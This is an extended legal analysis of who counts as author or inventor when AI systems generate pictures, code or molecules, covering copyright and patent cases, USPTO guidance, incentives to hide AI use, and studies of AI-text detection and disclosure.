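Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, object that the order quotes a demanding standard and then applies an easy one. The order cites American cases, including Sarony's, about the "mastermind" who controls the creative work as a whole, but it identifies the mastermind as the person who started the machine. The criticism is fair as far as those cases go, because Sarony, unlike Thaler, had arranged what appeared in the picture. The Registrar's defence is that he used the cases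 only as illustrations and based his decision on the Indian statute, whose wording refers to causing a work and doesn't mention controlling its appearance.

The Act therefore requires less than the American test does. But the Registrar said that owning or designing a system doesn't make somebody the author of everything it produces, and that the person's acts must have a sufficient connection with the particular work. This should favour users over AI companies, because the user starts the particular picture. However, he limited the decision to Thaler's facts, and Thaler had done far more preparation than someone who types a prompt.

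### One short prompt

Suppose the doctor in Ohio asks a current system for "a child using an asthma inhaler, for a patient leaflet" and gets an excellent picture at the first attempt. A court following *Li v. Liu* would find little personal expression to credit, because she changed no settings, made no corrections, and used words that another doctor might well type. The Beijing judges thought that the more specific a request is and the more it differs from other people's, the more clearly it shows personal expression. Careful records wouldn't help her, because they would show only that one request.

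The judges wrote that people contribute less as tools become more intelligent, and that copyright should keep encouraging them to create. But they still required some original input, and it is hard to find any in her request. A later court could protect her picture only by lowering that requirement.

None of the three cases was decided on whether the user could foresee the result, although unpredictability came up in Munich and in India. In Munich the defendant argued that users can't predict what AI will produce, but the judge decided the case on how much the claimant had left open. In India unpredictability helped, because a composition that nobody had fixed beforehand was less likely to be a mechanical product. The US Office had used much the same fact against Allen. A foreseeability test would also become easier to pass as systems improve and users contribute less. The doctor can now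 be fairly sure of getting a good picture of a child with an inhaler because the system needs less from her.

The European test would still exclude her picture from copyright, but only if the court looked into how she made it. The picture itself would show soft light, a reassuring expression and an uncluttered background, all of which a judge would credit to the photographer if it were a photograph. IPKat's *Skating between human magic and machine* criticizes the Munich court for making AI users prove what they had put in, while other authors can rely on the form of their work. It notes that the Court of Justice has allowed no extra requirements for particular categories of work.

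The complaint is a good one against the word "dominate", since photographers can have copyright in simple portraits where the camera recorded nearly everything. The demand for evidence is easier to defend. Judges could infer a person's choices from a finished picture because anything that wasn't an accident or already in front of the lens had to be that person's choice. That inference fails with an AI picture, so a judge can only learn whether the doctor chose the soft light by reading what she typed.

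In India she has a reasonable chance, because her request caused this picture to exist and the statute doesn't require her to have controlled how it looks. If a one-line request is enough, nearly everyone who uses an image generator will pass. The Indian rule would then settle who owns a picture, but it would no longer distinguish people who contributed a lot from those who contributed almost nothing.

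### The claim that AI works have no copyright

Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes people who see a popular AI video and say they will copy it because nobody owns it. He traces their confidence largely to three disputes, over *Zarya of the Dawn*, Allen's picture and Thaler's picture, and notes that all three are American.

He is right about that, and the claim is too broad even for the United States, where people can register the human part of a work that contains AI material. Guadamuz also suggests that many viral characters may have started as ordinary drawings that somebody later animated with AI.

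A narrower claim, that a person who only prompts has no copyright in the picture, has more support abroad than he implies. The Munich court denied copyright in three prompted logos, and the Czech court also refused protection. Preiss (2026), in *German copyright ruling signals emerging global divides on AI-assisted works*, sees an early and cautious Western consensus, with some Chinese courts taking a broader view. None of this is firmly settled, because the Munich ruling comes from a local court, the Indian one from a registrar, and the Beijing one from a court of first instance.

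Guadamuz cares most about software. Google reported this year that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and he argues that if AI output has no copyright, much of the code in a very profitable industry is now in the public domain. That is a reason for lawmakers to worry, but it doesn't show that prompting is authorship. Engineers also select, rewrite and arrange what the system produces, which can earn them copyright even under the American rules, so the exposed code is whatever they accept without reading. Publishers of open-source software have more to lose than Google does, because anyone can already see their code and their licences rely on copyright to bind strangers.

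The risk of copying a picture in reliance on the American cases also depends on where the copy is published. Thaler first published *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in Missouri, and the American courts have refused him copyright in it. In India, the Registrar has found the picture original and identified Thaler as its author, but it remains unregistered because he refuses to put his own name on the form.

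## Conception: who is the inventor in patent law

Patents are less flexible than copyright, which can cover the hand that the doctor redrew and leave the rest of her picture free to copy. A patent ends in numbered claims, each listing the elements of something that nobody else may make, use or sell without permission. One person, or several together, must have invented what each claim covers, and US courts identify the inventors by asking who conceived it.

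### An idea in somebody's mind

The leading case is *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), decided by the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. In October 1984 a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome chose AZT, a compound that chemists already knew how to make, for tests against two mouse viruses related to HIV. AZT worked well against both. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for treating AIDS with AZT, including doses.

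Nobody had yet tested AZT on HIV itself. The company had sent a coded sample to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health, who had a test that used the live virus, and on 20 February he phoned to report that the compound was active. Two makers of generic drugs later argued that Broder and a colleague were co-inventors, because until that call the company had only hoped that AZT would work against HIV.

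For five of the company's six patents, the judges rejected this argument. They held that conception is complete when the idea is so clear in the inventor's mind that carrying it out would take only ordinary skill, "without extensive research or experimentation". Inventors don't need to know, or even believe, that the idea will work. Testing whether it works is part of what lawyers call reduction to practice, and doing that for someone else's idea doesn't make a person an inventor. The judges accepted that very few people could have interpreted Broder's tests, but this didn't change the result.

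A goal doesn't count as conception either, so the company's search for an AIDS treatment would not have qualified before it settled on AZT. To conceive a new chemical compound, the inventor must know its structure and a workable way to make it, not just what it should do.

The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The Patent Office had found that use obvious in light of the other patents. The majority said this was irrelevant because the question was whether the named inventors had actually thought of the use before a patient study showed it, and they sent that question back to the trial court. Judge Alan Lourie dissented, comparing the result to treating aspirin for pain and aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as separate inventions.

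Conception therefore depends on what particular people had in mind. Because nobody else can observe this, courts look for corroboration, such as the company's draft application.

Conception requires recognizing the invention, so somebody who makes a new substance by accident and doesn't notice has not conceived it. But recognition alone may not be enough. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) pointed to a case in which the court held that a company had not conceived an invention by obtaining it from others and appreciating what it was. This limit matters more with AI systems, because a user who receives a finished answer may have nothing left to do except recognize it.

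### Thaler's container and flame

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on two inventions he called the "Fractal Container" and the "Neural Flame". He named DABUS as the sole inventor, submitted the inventor's sworn statement on its behalf, and filed a document transferring its rights to himself. The Patent Office refused the applications.

The Federal Circuit agreed with the Patent Office in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a human being. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and it refers to that individual as "himself or herself" but never as "itself". The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023.

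Thaler maintained that he contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and the Office didn't dispute this. The judges therefore had no reason to consider how much a person must contribute to be an inventor, and they expressly left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. They were not persuaded by South Africa's grant of patents with DABUS as the inventor, because the South African office was not interpreting the American statute.

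Courts in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Japan also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but they differed over Thaler's own position. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected his argument that owning the machine entitled him to patents on its inventions. It said the case might well have gone differently if he had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled in January 2025 that an inventor must be human and left any change to the legislature.

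Thaler had more success in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice in June 2024 accepted a form that named him as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court reasoned that a person who significantly influenced the result can be its inventor even if an AI system found the solution, and that mentioning DABUS was not a reason to reject the form. In June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court likewise allowed an application to proceed with Thaler as the inventor.

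Thaler could not have used the German form in the United States without contradicting himself, because he had told the American courts that he had no part in the conception. The German court decided only what an applicant may write on the form, because German examiners don't check whether the person named there really is the inventor. If a competitor challenged Thaler's right to the patent, a court would still have to examine what he had done.

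### Two sets of instructions for examiners

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office borrowed a test for human co-inventors from *Pannu*, a 1998 case. Under the three *Pannu* factors, each joint inventor must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, make a contribution of sufficient quality, and do more than explain well-known concepts to the others.

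The USPTO applied these factors to one person working with an AI system, almost as if the system were a colleague. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim, and the applicant had to cancel or amend any claim that lacked a significant human contribution.

The Office added that presenting a problem to a system was not enough to make somebody an inventor, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Designing or training a system for a specific problem could also make somebody an inventor, whereas owning or overseeing a system could not. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the Office published two worked examples, one about a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and one about a compound for treating cancer.

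Since the USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025, the *Pannu* factors apply only to disputes among humans. Examiners are now to treat AI systems like laboratory equipment or research databases and ask only whether the person conceived the invention. A person has done so if they knew every element of the claim so clearly that only ordinary skill was needed to carry out the invention. The new notice contains no worked examples.

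Each version is stricter than the other in one respect. In 2024 the person had to contribute only a share of the invention, but the Office judged whether that share was good enough. Now the person must have the complete idea, but the Office no longer weighs how much of it came from them.

### Fifty molecules

Suppose a chemist wants to block a protein that certain tumours need to grow. She asks a model for a molecule that binds to it, and the model returns fifty, each with its structure and a way to make it. She picks number 31, makes it and finds that it binds. Her employer applies for a patent on molecule 31 and names her as the inventor.

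Suppose first that her request was one line long and that she picked 31 because the model had ranked it highest. Under the 2024 guidance she is probably not an inventor, because she presented a problem and then recognized the answer. The 2025 guidance could support either result. She had only a goal until the list arrived, and then she knew the structure and how to make it, which is everything the claim covers. The Office hasn't explained whether an inventor may acquire that knowledge from the AI system all at once.

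The chemist's laboratory work doesn't clearly make her an inventor. The Office accepted in 2024 that a successful experiment with an AI system's output could sometimes make a person an inventor. But that idea comes from cases where nobody had a definite invention until the experiment succeeded. In two cases about genes, for instance, scientists who claimed a stretch of DNA hadn't conceived it until they learned its sequence. The chemist could see the structure of molecule 31 before she made it, so her test looks more like Broder's.

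The chemist might instead have written a detailed prompt naming the pocket on the protein where the molecule should sit, the chemical core it should have and two bonds it should form. This could count as a significant contribution under the 2024 guidance. Under the 2025 guidance it falls short on its own, because even a precise list of requirements leaves much of the structure open. The older guidance is more generous to her in this case, unless she can count what she learned from the output.

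Now suppose that her request was short but she chose carefully. She rejects some molecules as unstable and others as toxic, and keeps molecule 31 because she expects it to spare a similar protein in the heart, which the model hadn't mentioned. In 2024 the Office thought that recognizing an output was least likely to make someone an inventor when any ordinary chemist would see its usefulness. Her choice took more insight than that, so she would have had a reasonable chance of being considered an inventor.

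IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* argues that someone who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has, in substance, described the invention as precisely as the law requires. This is hard to reconcile with *Burroughs Wellcome*, in which the Federal Circuit held that an inventor's reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant to conception. A chemist who doesn't know why a molecule works can also draw its structure as exactly as one who does.

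Her reasons are still evidence that she did more than accept the model's ranking, and they may also support a separate claim. If she was the one who saw that compound 31 would spare the heart, she may have conceived a use that depends on that property, much as the Burroughs Wellcome scientists conceived a use for AZT, a compound they hadn't designed. Their example doesn't help her claim the molecule itself, because AZT was an old compound and they patented its use, whereas the model gave her both the new molecule and its purpose.

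Finally, suppose she sees that the liver would quickly break down one part of molecule 31, and she replaces that part with another, producing a molecule that is not on the list. She is the inventor of the new molecule under both sets of guidance, though this doesn't make her the inventor of 31.

The 2025 guidance is more generous than the 2024 guidance if the change is small. In 2024 the Office would have weighed the quality of the change against the whole molecule, and a swap that any chemist would try might not have been enough. Under the current guidance she only needs to have had the definite idea of the altered molecule. Whether a minor change deserves a patent falls under the separate requirement that an invention not be obvious, which a later section covers.

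### Can somebody conceive by reading?

The chemist who made the one-line request has read the entry for molecule 31, understands it and could describe it to any colleague. The case for calling her an inventor begins with the definition of conception, which does not require the parts of the idea to come from any particular source. The Office asks whether the person "possessed knowledge" of every element, and she has that knowledge.

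Old cases also support the chemist. The USPTO relies on a rule that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others" without making those people co-inventors. In its 1853 decision on the telegraph, the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether Samuel Morse had learned what he needed from books or from conversations with experts. The USPTO extends this rule to AI systems, which it says may generate ideas and still be tools. The chemist also isn't taking credit from another person, because no other person had the idea.

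Understanding every element of an invention does not amount to conceiving it, because a person can learn those elements from a rival's laboratory notebook or a patent without inventing anything. US law also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the "original" inventor.

The Morse rule doesn't remove this difficulty, because it establishes that help doesn't disqualify an inventor, but a court must still find an inventor. Morse gathered scientific information and used it in a telegraph of his own, whereas the chemist received the complete molecule. The Office describes AI systems as tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that a human conceived it.

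A person who suggests a single idea can be an inventor. In *In re Verhoef* (2018), a man had designed a harness for his dog but needed a way to connect its cord to the dog's toes, and a veterinarian suggested one. Although he understood and used her suggestion, the Federal Circuit held that her idea was a significant contribution, so he was not the sole inventor and could not patent the harness in his name alone.

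If the suggestion had come from an AI system, he would have had nobody to add as an inventor. A court could treat the whole harness as his invention because he had used a tool, or it could hold that no person had conceived the toe connection. The 2025 guidance points towards the first result, so the same suggestion would count against him if it came from a veterinarian but not if it came from a machine. This odd difference may follow from the rule that only people can be inventors, since the law divides credit among people and he would be the only person involved.

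Thaler's case makes it difficult to extend this to a person who merely read the answer. He understood DABUS's output well enough to apply for patents on it. If understanding an invention counted as conceiving it, he had conceived both inventions by the time he filed, even though he said he hadn't. The Federal Circuit didn't have to decide whether he had, because the Patent Office had accepted his account. But it would be strange if he had lost only because he didn't know that reading the output made him an inventor.

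The old cases fit the dog owner better than the chemist with the one-line request, because he already had most of a design and adopted a solution to one problem within it, while she had only a goal and received an entire molecule. A court that follows those cases should accept him as an inventor even if his adviser was an AI system, and should reject her claim to molecule 31. The chemist who chose molecule 31 for her own reasons falls between them, and neither the cases nor the current guidance settles her claim.

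A court wouldn't have to follow the Office's guidance. The Office said in 2024 that its guidance lacked the force of law, and IPWatchdog describes the 2025 notice as examination policy that the next administration could change. An employer could therefore receive a patent on molecule 31 under today's guidance and lose it in court years later.

### The inventor whom Fortress couldn't find

A case about deck railings has made mistakes about inventorship more serious. Fortress Iron sells railing panels strung with cables, which its owner and an employee developed with help from two men, Lin and Huang. Lin and Huang worked for the company's quality-control contact in China and suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables. Fortress named neither man as an inventor on its two patents.

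Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement, and during the lawsuit Digger pointed out that the patent didn't name Lin and Huang as inventors. Fortress conceded that both men were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him to the patent, but it couldn't find Huang, who had left his employer years earlier without a forwarding address.

Section 256 of the Patent Act lets the Patent Office correct a patent's list of inventors if all the people involved apply together. A court can also order a correction, but only after giving notice and a hearing to "all parties concerned". Fortress asked the court to add Huang as an inventor without giving him notice, arguing that he had no financial interest in the patents because his rights had passed to his employer and then to Fortress.

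The trial court refused and held both patents invalid, and the Federal Circuit agreed in April 2026. Judge Lourie, who dissented in the AZT case, wrote the opinion (Bloomberg Law, *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit*, 2026). The court reasoned that a co-inventor is always a party concerned, because being named has legal and financial consequences that the co-inventor may want to contest. It held that section 256 can save a patent "only to the extent that its statutory requirements are met", according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026).

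The more important part of the ruling is that an inventorship error invalidates a patent if it can't be corrected. The law says that such an error doesn't invalidate a patent "if it can be corrected", and the judges read this to imply that an uncorrectable error does. Fortress had argued that naming some of the inventors was enough. It also relied on Congress's repeal of the provision that denied a patent to anyone who "did not himself invent" its subject. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the court answered that this provision had barred people who weren't inventors from getting patents, and that its repeal didn't excuse anyone from naming the actual inventors.

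In May, Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the court to reconsider. Fortress argued that the ruling gives every contributor a "kill switch", since an inventor who moved to a competitor could demand the removal of their name and so invalidate the patent. This seems exaggerated. The statute requires notice and a hearing, and a court that has heard an inventor's objection can still order the correction. Fortress's complaint about missing people is stronger, because a patent owner can't find someone who has disappeared, however careful it is after the patent issues. In a footnote, the company disclosed that it had since found Huang and asked the Office to add him.

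### "No human conceived this"

Huang could at least be added as an inventor once Fortress found him, but an AI system can't be. If a patent on molecule 31 names the chemist and a court decides that she didn't conceive it, removing her name leaves no inventor, and no other person can replace her. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients two weeks after the ruling, concluded that such a patent would appear to be impossible to save. The firm advised companies accused of infringement to ask about the use of AI when they collect evidence from the other side.

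This advice is understandable because, under the ruling, a company accused of infringement has to show that the named people weren't the inventors and that nobody can correct the list. It doesn't have to show that a real inventor was cheated or that anyone meant to deceive the Office. The chemist's employer will also have created much of the evidence, because her request and the fifty structures may still be in a log. Lin and Huang became an issue in the same way, during a lawsuit about something else.

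But the defence is narrow. Under *Fortress Iron*, a patent must name all its inventors, and an AI system is not an inventor in law. If the dog owner's adviser was an AI system, a patent that names only the owner therefore omits no inventor. To defeat the patent, a challenger would have to argue that the owner never conceived the complete harness, and under the 2025 guidance, his understanding and use of the suggestion may be enough for conception. The defence works best in cases like the one-line request, where the named person contributed no part of the solution.

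The burden of proof narrows it further. US courts presume that a patent is valid unless a challenger proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. IPWatchdog notes that a record too sparse to show who conceived an invention is also too sparse to prove that the named inventor didn't. If the chemist's log is gone and she testifies that she worked out the main features of molecule 31 before consulting the model, the challenger may have little evidence to contradict her. If the log survives and contains one line, she will have difficulty explaining it. A later section covers record-keeping and false statements.

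The presumption doesn't help the employer outside this kind of lawsuit. A company considering a license to the patent can ask the employer to show who conceived the molecule, and can offer less or decline the license if the evidence is weak. The employer would also have to prove its account in a derivation proceeding, in which the Patent Office decides whether one applicant took an invention from another. Even in court, winning on inventorship can be expensive for the employer, because it may have to produce its records and have the chemist testify under oath before the judge considers infringement.

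## Proving and faking a human contribution

The Patent Office and the Copyright Office rely mostly on what applicants tell them, because nobody at either office saw the work. When the chemist's employer names her as the inventor of molecule 31, the Patent Office presumes that she is, and the Copyright Office will probably believe the doctor when she registers the copyright in her leaflet.

### What applicants have to disclose

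The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires anyone who applies to register a copyright to disclose AI material that is more than trivial, exclude it from the claim and briefly say what the human author contributed. In a webinar that June, the Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), staff explained that applicants should ask whether the AI material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. If somebody draws a car and a deer and AI adds a forest behind them, the applicant must disclose the forest, but there is nothing to disclose if AI only sharpens the drawing.

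The duty to disclose AI use covers what ends up in the work. In one of the Office's invented examples, a novelist with writer's block asks AI for plot points, character names and dialogue, then writes the book entirely herself, so she needn't mention the AI. But a children's author who uses AI six or seven times to finish a rhyme must disclaim those lines.

Applicants don't have to give much detail. "Some text generated by AI" is enough, and staff promised never to ask for a spreadsheet of every use. An applicant who left something out can correct the record with a supplementary registration.

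In two of the best-known cases, the Office learned about the AI from outside the application. It took the claim to *Zarya of the Dawn* "at face value" until Kashtanova announced on social media that the AI artwork had been registered, and it knew about Allen's picture from the press. It is unlikely to question an applicant whose use of AI gets no publicity. In June 2023 it knew of fewer than 100 claims involving AI material, while it received more than 500,000 applications a year.

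The Patent Office presumes that the people named on the application's data sheet or in the inventor's oath are the actual inventors, according to Dinsmore's *Revised Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (Implements Executive Order 14179)*. It applies the same inventorship standard whether or not anyone used AI, so an examiner has little reason to ask the chemist how she arrived at molecule 31.

### What happens to people who lie

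A false copyright application mainly puts the registration at risk. The Copyright Office can cancel it, and a court can disregard it under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act. The owner keeps any copyright they had and can apply again, but the delay can be expensive. Owners of American works need a registration before they can sue, and those who register late usually can't claim statutory damages or legal fees for copying that began before they registered. The Act also sets a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly false statements.

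Section 411(b) applies only if the applicant knew that the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The Supreme Court read the first condition generously to applicants in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs together, which the rules allowed only for designs published as a unit. JURIST's *US Supreme Court rules mistakes of law can excuse copyright registration inaccuracies* (2022) reports that the company had sold some of them exclusively to certain customers. When Unicolors sued H&M for copying, H&M challenged the registration. The Court held by six votes to three that "lack of either factual or legal knowledge" can excuse an error (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Victory for Unicolors*, 2022). The law firm Winston & Strawn concluded that even an unreasonable mistake of law won't invalidate a registration.

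If the doctor registers her whole picture because she sincerely believes that prompting made her its author, she may keep her registration. A publisher with copyright lawyers would find it harder to argue that it held such a belief, because judges may infer knowledge from an applicant's experience. The second condition also helps the doctor. Staff said in the webinar that disclosing AI material only occasionally leads to refusal, so she could argue that the Office would have registered her text and the redrawn hand even if she had disclosed the rest. The Office would probably reply that it refuses applicants who also claim the AI material, as it refused Allen.

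A patent is unenforceable if the applicant deceived the Patent Office, but this is hard to prove. Under *Therasense* (2011), as IPWatchdog explains, a challenger must show that the Office would not have granted the patent had it known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive it. A thin record isn't evidence of intent. Invalidity is the greater danger for the chemist's employer, because after *Fortress Iron* an inventorship error that can't be corrected invalidates the patent even if everyone was honest.

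### When hiding the AI pays

A simple model shows how little these sanctions deter. Suppose a publisher registers a picture book's illustrations as human work when they came straight from an image generator. If nobody finds out, it earns V more than it would have by being honest, because other companies pay to use the pictures. If it is caught, it ends up L worse off than if it had been honest. When the chance of detection is p, hiding the AI gains the publisher (1 − p)V − pL on average, which is positive whenever p is below V/(V + L).

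If V is $100,000 and L is $25,000, hiding the AI pays unless the chance of detection, p, is above 80%. The real chance is probably far lower, because somebody has to copy the pictures, the dispute has to become serious, and the other side has to suspect AI and then prove it. If one book in ten ends in a dispute, the other side raises AI in half of those disputes, and it proves AI use in half the cases where it raises it, p is 2.5%. L would then have to exceed $3.9 million for honesty to pay better.

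V is also larger and L smaller when the person contributed less. The chemist who typed one line would get no patent if she told the truth, so V is the whole value of the patent and L is little more than legal costs. If her employer's patent also covered the altered molecule that she did invent, deceiving the Office about molecule 31 would make the claim to the altered molecule unenforceable too. The doctor also risks losing the registration that covers the text she wrote herself.

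The model leaves out conscience, which probably keeps many applicants honest. It also treats each application separately. In practice, a publisher caught once may find rivals checking its other two hundred books, and an attorney who files a knowingly false statement risks her licence. These risks make L larger, but at a 2.5% chance of detection L has to be thirty-nine times V to deter a false claim.

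### Ways of faking it

The easiest way to game the rules is to say nothing about using AI. Making token edits takes slightly more effort. The publisher could have an illustrator change a few details on each page and then register "revisions to AI-generated artwork". The Office found Kashtanova's change to the heroine's lips too slight to protect, and copyright in larger edits would cover only those edits. But the brief statement in the registration doesn't have to identify them, so a rival who looks it up can't tell which parts of a page are free to copy, and may decide that a licence is cheaper than a lawsuit.

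Some of the Office's advice could be misused in the same way. Staff recommended registering the human version of a work before applying AI to it, because the applicant then has nothing to disclose. An author who wrote a book in Spanish, for example, can sensibly register the Spanish text and never register the AI translation. But a publisher could pay somebody to make a rough sketch for each illustration, register the sketches and publish only the AI pictures. Every statement on the form would be true, but the publisher could use the registration against a copier only if the copied picture took something from the sketch.

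Patent applicants can make it look as if they had an idea before the AI did. The chemist might read the entry for molecule 31 on Tuesday and note on Thursday, perhaps sincerely, that she had been thinking for some time about a molecule with that core. She could also create a misleading log. *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI Assisted Inventions*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, suggests that "crafting insightful prompts may now suffice" for inventorship. So she opens a new session and asks for a molecule with that core, in that pocket, with those two bonds, using details she learned from the list of fifty. The model returns molecule 31 again, and the new log makes it look as if she had the idea first. Only the earlier log would show that the model had already proposed the molecule.

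### What a detector can show

AI-text detectors have become good at recognizing plain machine prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, while the best commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no errors. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Two flagged none of 495 passages by human writers, and the third flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of passages that a model had written from a short prompt. When the model first read five samples of an author's work and imitated them, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

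General-purpose models can now detect AI-generated text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and a simple prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. A detector's verdict is therefore strong evidence against someone who registers a novel as their own when it came from a plain prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 also named the right company for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which would help a litigant find better evidence by showing whose records to ask for.

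Detectors do much less well when a person and a machine have shared the work, which is when an answer matters most legally. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two detectors on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. But when they asked a model to improve the abstracts' prose, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that scores reveal traces of a model in the wording, "not ownership of the ideas". They also found that software sold for disguising AI text defeated both detectors almost completely.

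An author who has a model polish an abstract may still own a good deal of it, since much of their expression can survive the polishing. The flag doesn't show how much. For inventions the wording hardly matters, because the question is who had the idea. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge ideas separately from prose, but defined ideas broadly, as what an author decides to say. When people wrote from a model's ideas in their own words, the leading closed models recognized the source of the ideas in between 30% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 98% (Claude Fable 5.2) of cases. The best result is impressive, but recognizing the kinds of plot a model tends to produce is much less than showing who first thought of molecule 31.

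For pictures, a provenance record may help. With Content Credentials, for example, a file carries a signed history that can show which software made or edited it. Taking a screenshot removes the history, so a missing history proves nothing. Even a complete history shows only that somebody used an image generator and then Photoshop, and is little evidence of who determined the pose. The time-lapse recording that led the Office to register *American Cheese* was far more useful, because it showed Keirsey choosing one region after another.

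### How often people disclose

Scientific publishing gives the best measurements of what happens when people must report their own use of AI. Most journals that have a policy on AI require authors to disclose its use. For *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed AI writing help. For early 2025, they estimated that about forty papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

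In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles, and it flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. They read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI.

The size of the gap between AI use and disclosure is uncertain because detection and disclosure measure different things. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses Sweeney and colleagues' finding of 90% AI use and 1% disclosure, and suggests that an oversensitive detector and unclear rules may explain part of the gap. Detectors can also miss AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in the medical journal JAMA Network Open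 by March 2025, but it flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used AI.

*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) shows why disclosure and detection often disagree. Fourie assembled 56,585 economics working papers. Since 2022, only about one in eight papers flagged by a detector disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven papers that disclosed it was flagged. Four in five of the disclosures he could assess mentioned coding, data work or analysis, which leaves no mark on the prose. Some undisclosed use therefore cannot be detected from the text.

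Among Fourie's papers, disclosure of AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five by the autumn of 2026. Disclosure also depends on how authors are asked. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, and 64% of its 19,525 submissions for 2026 had a disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, compared this with 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP, a language-technology conference that let authors disclose in a checklist or the main text.

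Many of these statements contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions from unrelated authors. It says the authors developed all the ideas themselves, and Pangram flags it as AI-generated. Almost all the ICLR disclosures mention using AI to polish the text, which researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought hardly needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mention using it to generate synthetic data, which the same researchers rated as most in need of disclosure. A copyright form that accepts "some text generated by AI" encourages the same kind of boilerplate.

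Scientists have their own reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Matsubara's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026) notes that authors may fear a lower score for a polished manuscript that admits to AI help. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to. In the model's terms, V for these researchers is a slightly better chance of publication, which seems to be enough for many of them. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out one clear benefit of disclosure for honest researchers, which is that a statement made in advance is useful evidence if a detector later overstates how much the AI did.

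### Most new code

Software companies openly report how much of their code AI writes. Besides Google's 75% of new code, Guadamuz cites roughly 80% at OpenAI, 20% to 30% at Microsoft in early 2025, and one estimate of about half of all new code. These figures don't all measure the same thing, and none measures how closely an engineer specified or rewrote the code. Licences, mergers and company valuations are still based on the assumption that somebody owns it.

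Defendants rarely challenge the copyright in code by arguing that AI wrote it, for several reasons. Companies keep most source code secret, so contracts and trade secret law protect it regardless of who wrote it. Someone who copies the code will usually have copied older, human-written parts as well. And if the defendant is itself a software company, winning the argument could put its own product in the public domain.

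A company that registers a new version of a program has to exclude any AI-written code that is more than trivial. Judging from the webinar's examples, a phrase such as "some code generated by AI" would be enough. A company that omits this exclusion will struggle to plead ignorance under *Unicolors* if it has told investors that AI writes three-quarters of its new code. The question is perhaps more likely to come up first in a merger, where the buyer can ask for the records before it pays.

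### Would better records solve the problem?

Many lawyers recommend keeping better records, which is often good advice for copyright. Expression is visible, so a series of drafts can show which features of a picture changed and which of the doctor's words changed them. Li kept enough settings to recreate the Beijing portrait in front of the judges.

Conception is harder to document because it happens in somebody's mind. IPWatchdog gives the example of an engineer who asks a model for a mechanism that resists rotation during installation. The log proves when she asked and what the model answered, but not that she had a solution in mind before the answer arrived. IPWatchdog says more records can mean "more proof of activity and no more proof of conception". It recommends that inventors write a dated statement at the time, describing the solution and what the AI contributed, and keep a record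 of the options they rejected and why.

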